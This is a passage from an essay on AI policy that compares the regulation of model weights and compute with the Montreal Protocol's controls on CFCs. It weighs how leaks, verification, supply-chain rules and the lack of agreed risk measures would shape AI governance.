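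PCBs are a slightly closer comparison, because the quantity of contaminated oil could grow after production ended. But PCBs became more dilute as they spread, whereas every copy of a model works as well as the original.

Recovery of model weights is also impossible to verify. An official can weigh the gas removed from a chiller but cannot confirm that someone who deleted a model kept no other copy. Once weights are public, the developer cannot recall them or force users to install a correction, and users can remove information about where the model came from.

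The comparison makes published models look worse than they are in some respects. Nearly all the CFC in a bank eventually escapes and damages ozone, but most copies of a model may do no harm, and many are useful to people who could not afford a closed one. A model that is dangerous because it can find software flaws also becomes less dangerous as programmers fix them.

Model weights that a company keeps private are like gas still at the factory. The company can guard them in a few places, although thieves could still steal them. Belfield reported in 2024 that no company's security was likely to stop organised criminals or dishonest employees, let alone a hostile state. Preventing a leak is therefore much more valuable than trying to clean one up, and a government with only five large developers to supervise could check their security fairly easily.

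### How far the ozone comparison goes

The comparison is most persuasive at the top of the supply chain. Governments could write rules for ASML, TSMC and a few chip designers more easily than the EPA wrote them for CFC producers. The chips also go into large data centres that are hard to hide, and the owners of these centres keep buying new chips.

One possible objection is that the Montreal Protocol was an unusually easy case because less money was at stake. OpenAI alone expects to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, at least a hundred times the yearly value of all the CFCs covered by American companies' allowances. CFCs were also a minor product for DuPont, while AI models are nearly the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic.

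This argument relies partly on hindsight, since DuPont resisted regulation for years and no substitute was ready when the ozone talks began. Governments could start with modest rules for AI and tighten them later, as the treaty's members did. But they would need a way to judge which models were too dangerous, and the ozone negotiators had a clearer basis for judging which chemicals were.

By 1988 scientists had measured the loss of ozone and could estimate how much a given cut in CFCs would help. The AI companies that signed the accord agree that hacking and biological and chemical weapons are risks worth monitoring, but there is no accepted measure of how much risk a model adds. Compute is a rough stand-in for that risk, and the researcher Sara Hooker, whom Ansari quotes, calls the relationship between the two "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". A serious accident might produce more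 agreement, as the ozone hole did, though governments could still disagree about whether the model, its user or a careless company was to blame.

AI developers also have no obvious equivalent of the substitutes that made CFC limits attractive to DuPont. A developer that gives up training a more capable model has only its existing models to sell, and customers may leave for a competitor. Strict safety rules might still suit a large developer if smaller ones could not afford to follow them, as Stigler's theory would predict. The rules would be more attractive if customers would pay extra for a safer model, but that model would have to be nearly as capable as competitors' models trained without the rules.
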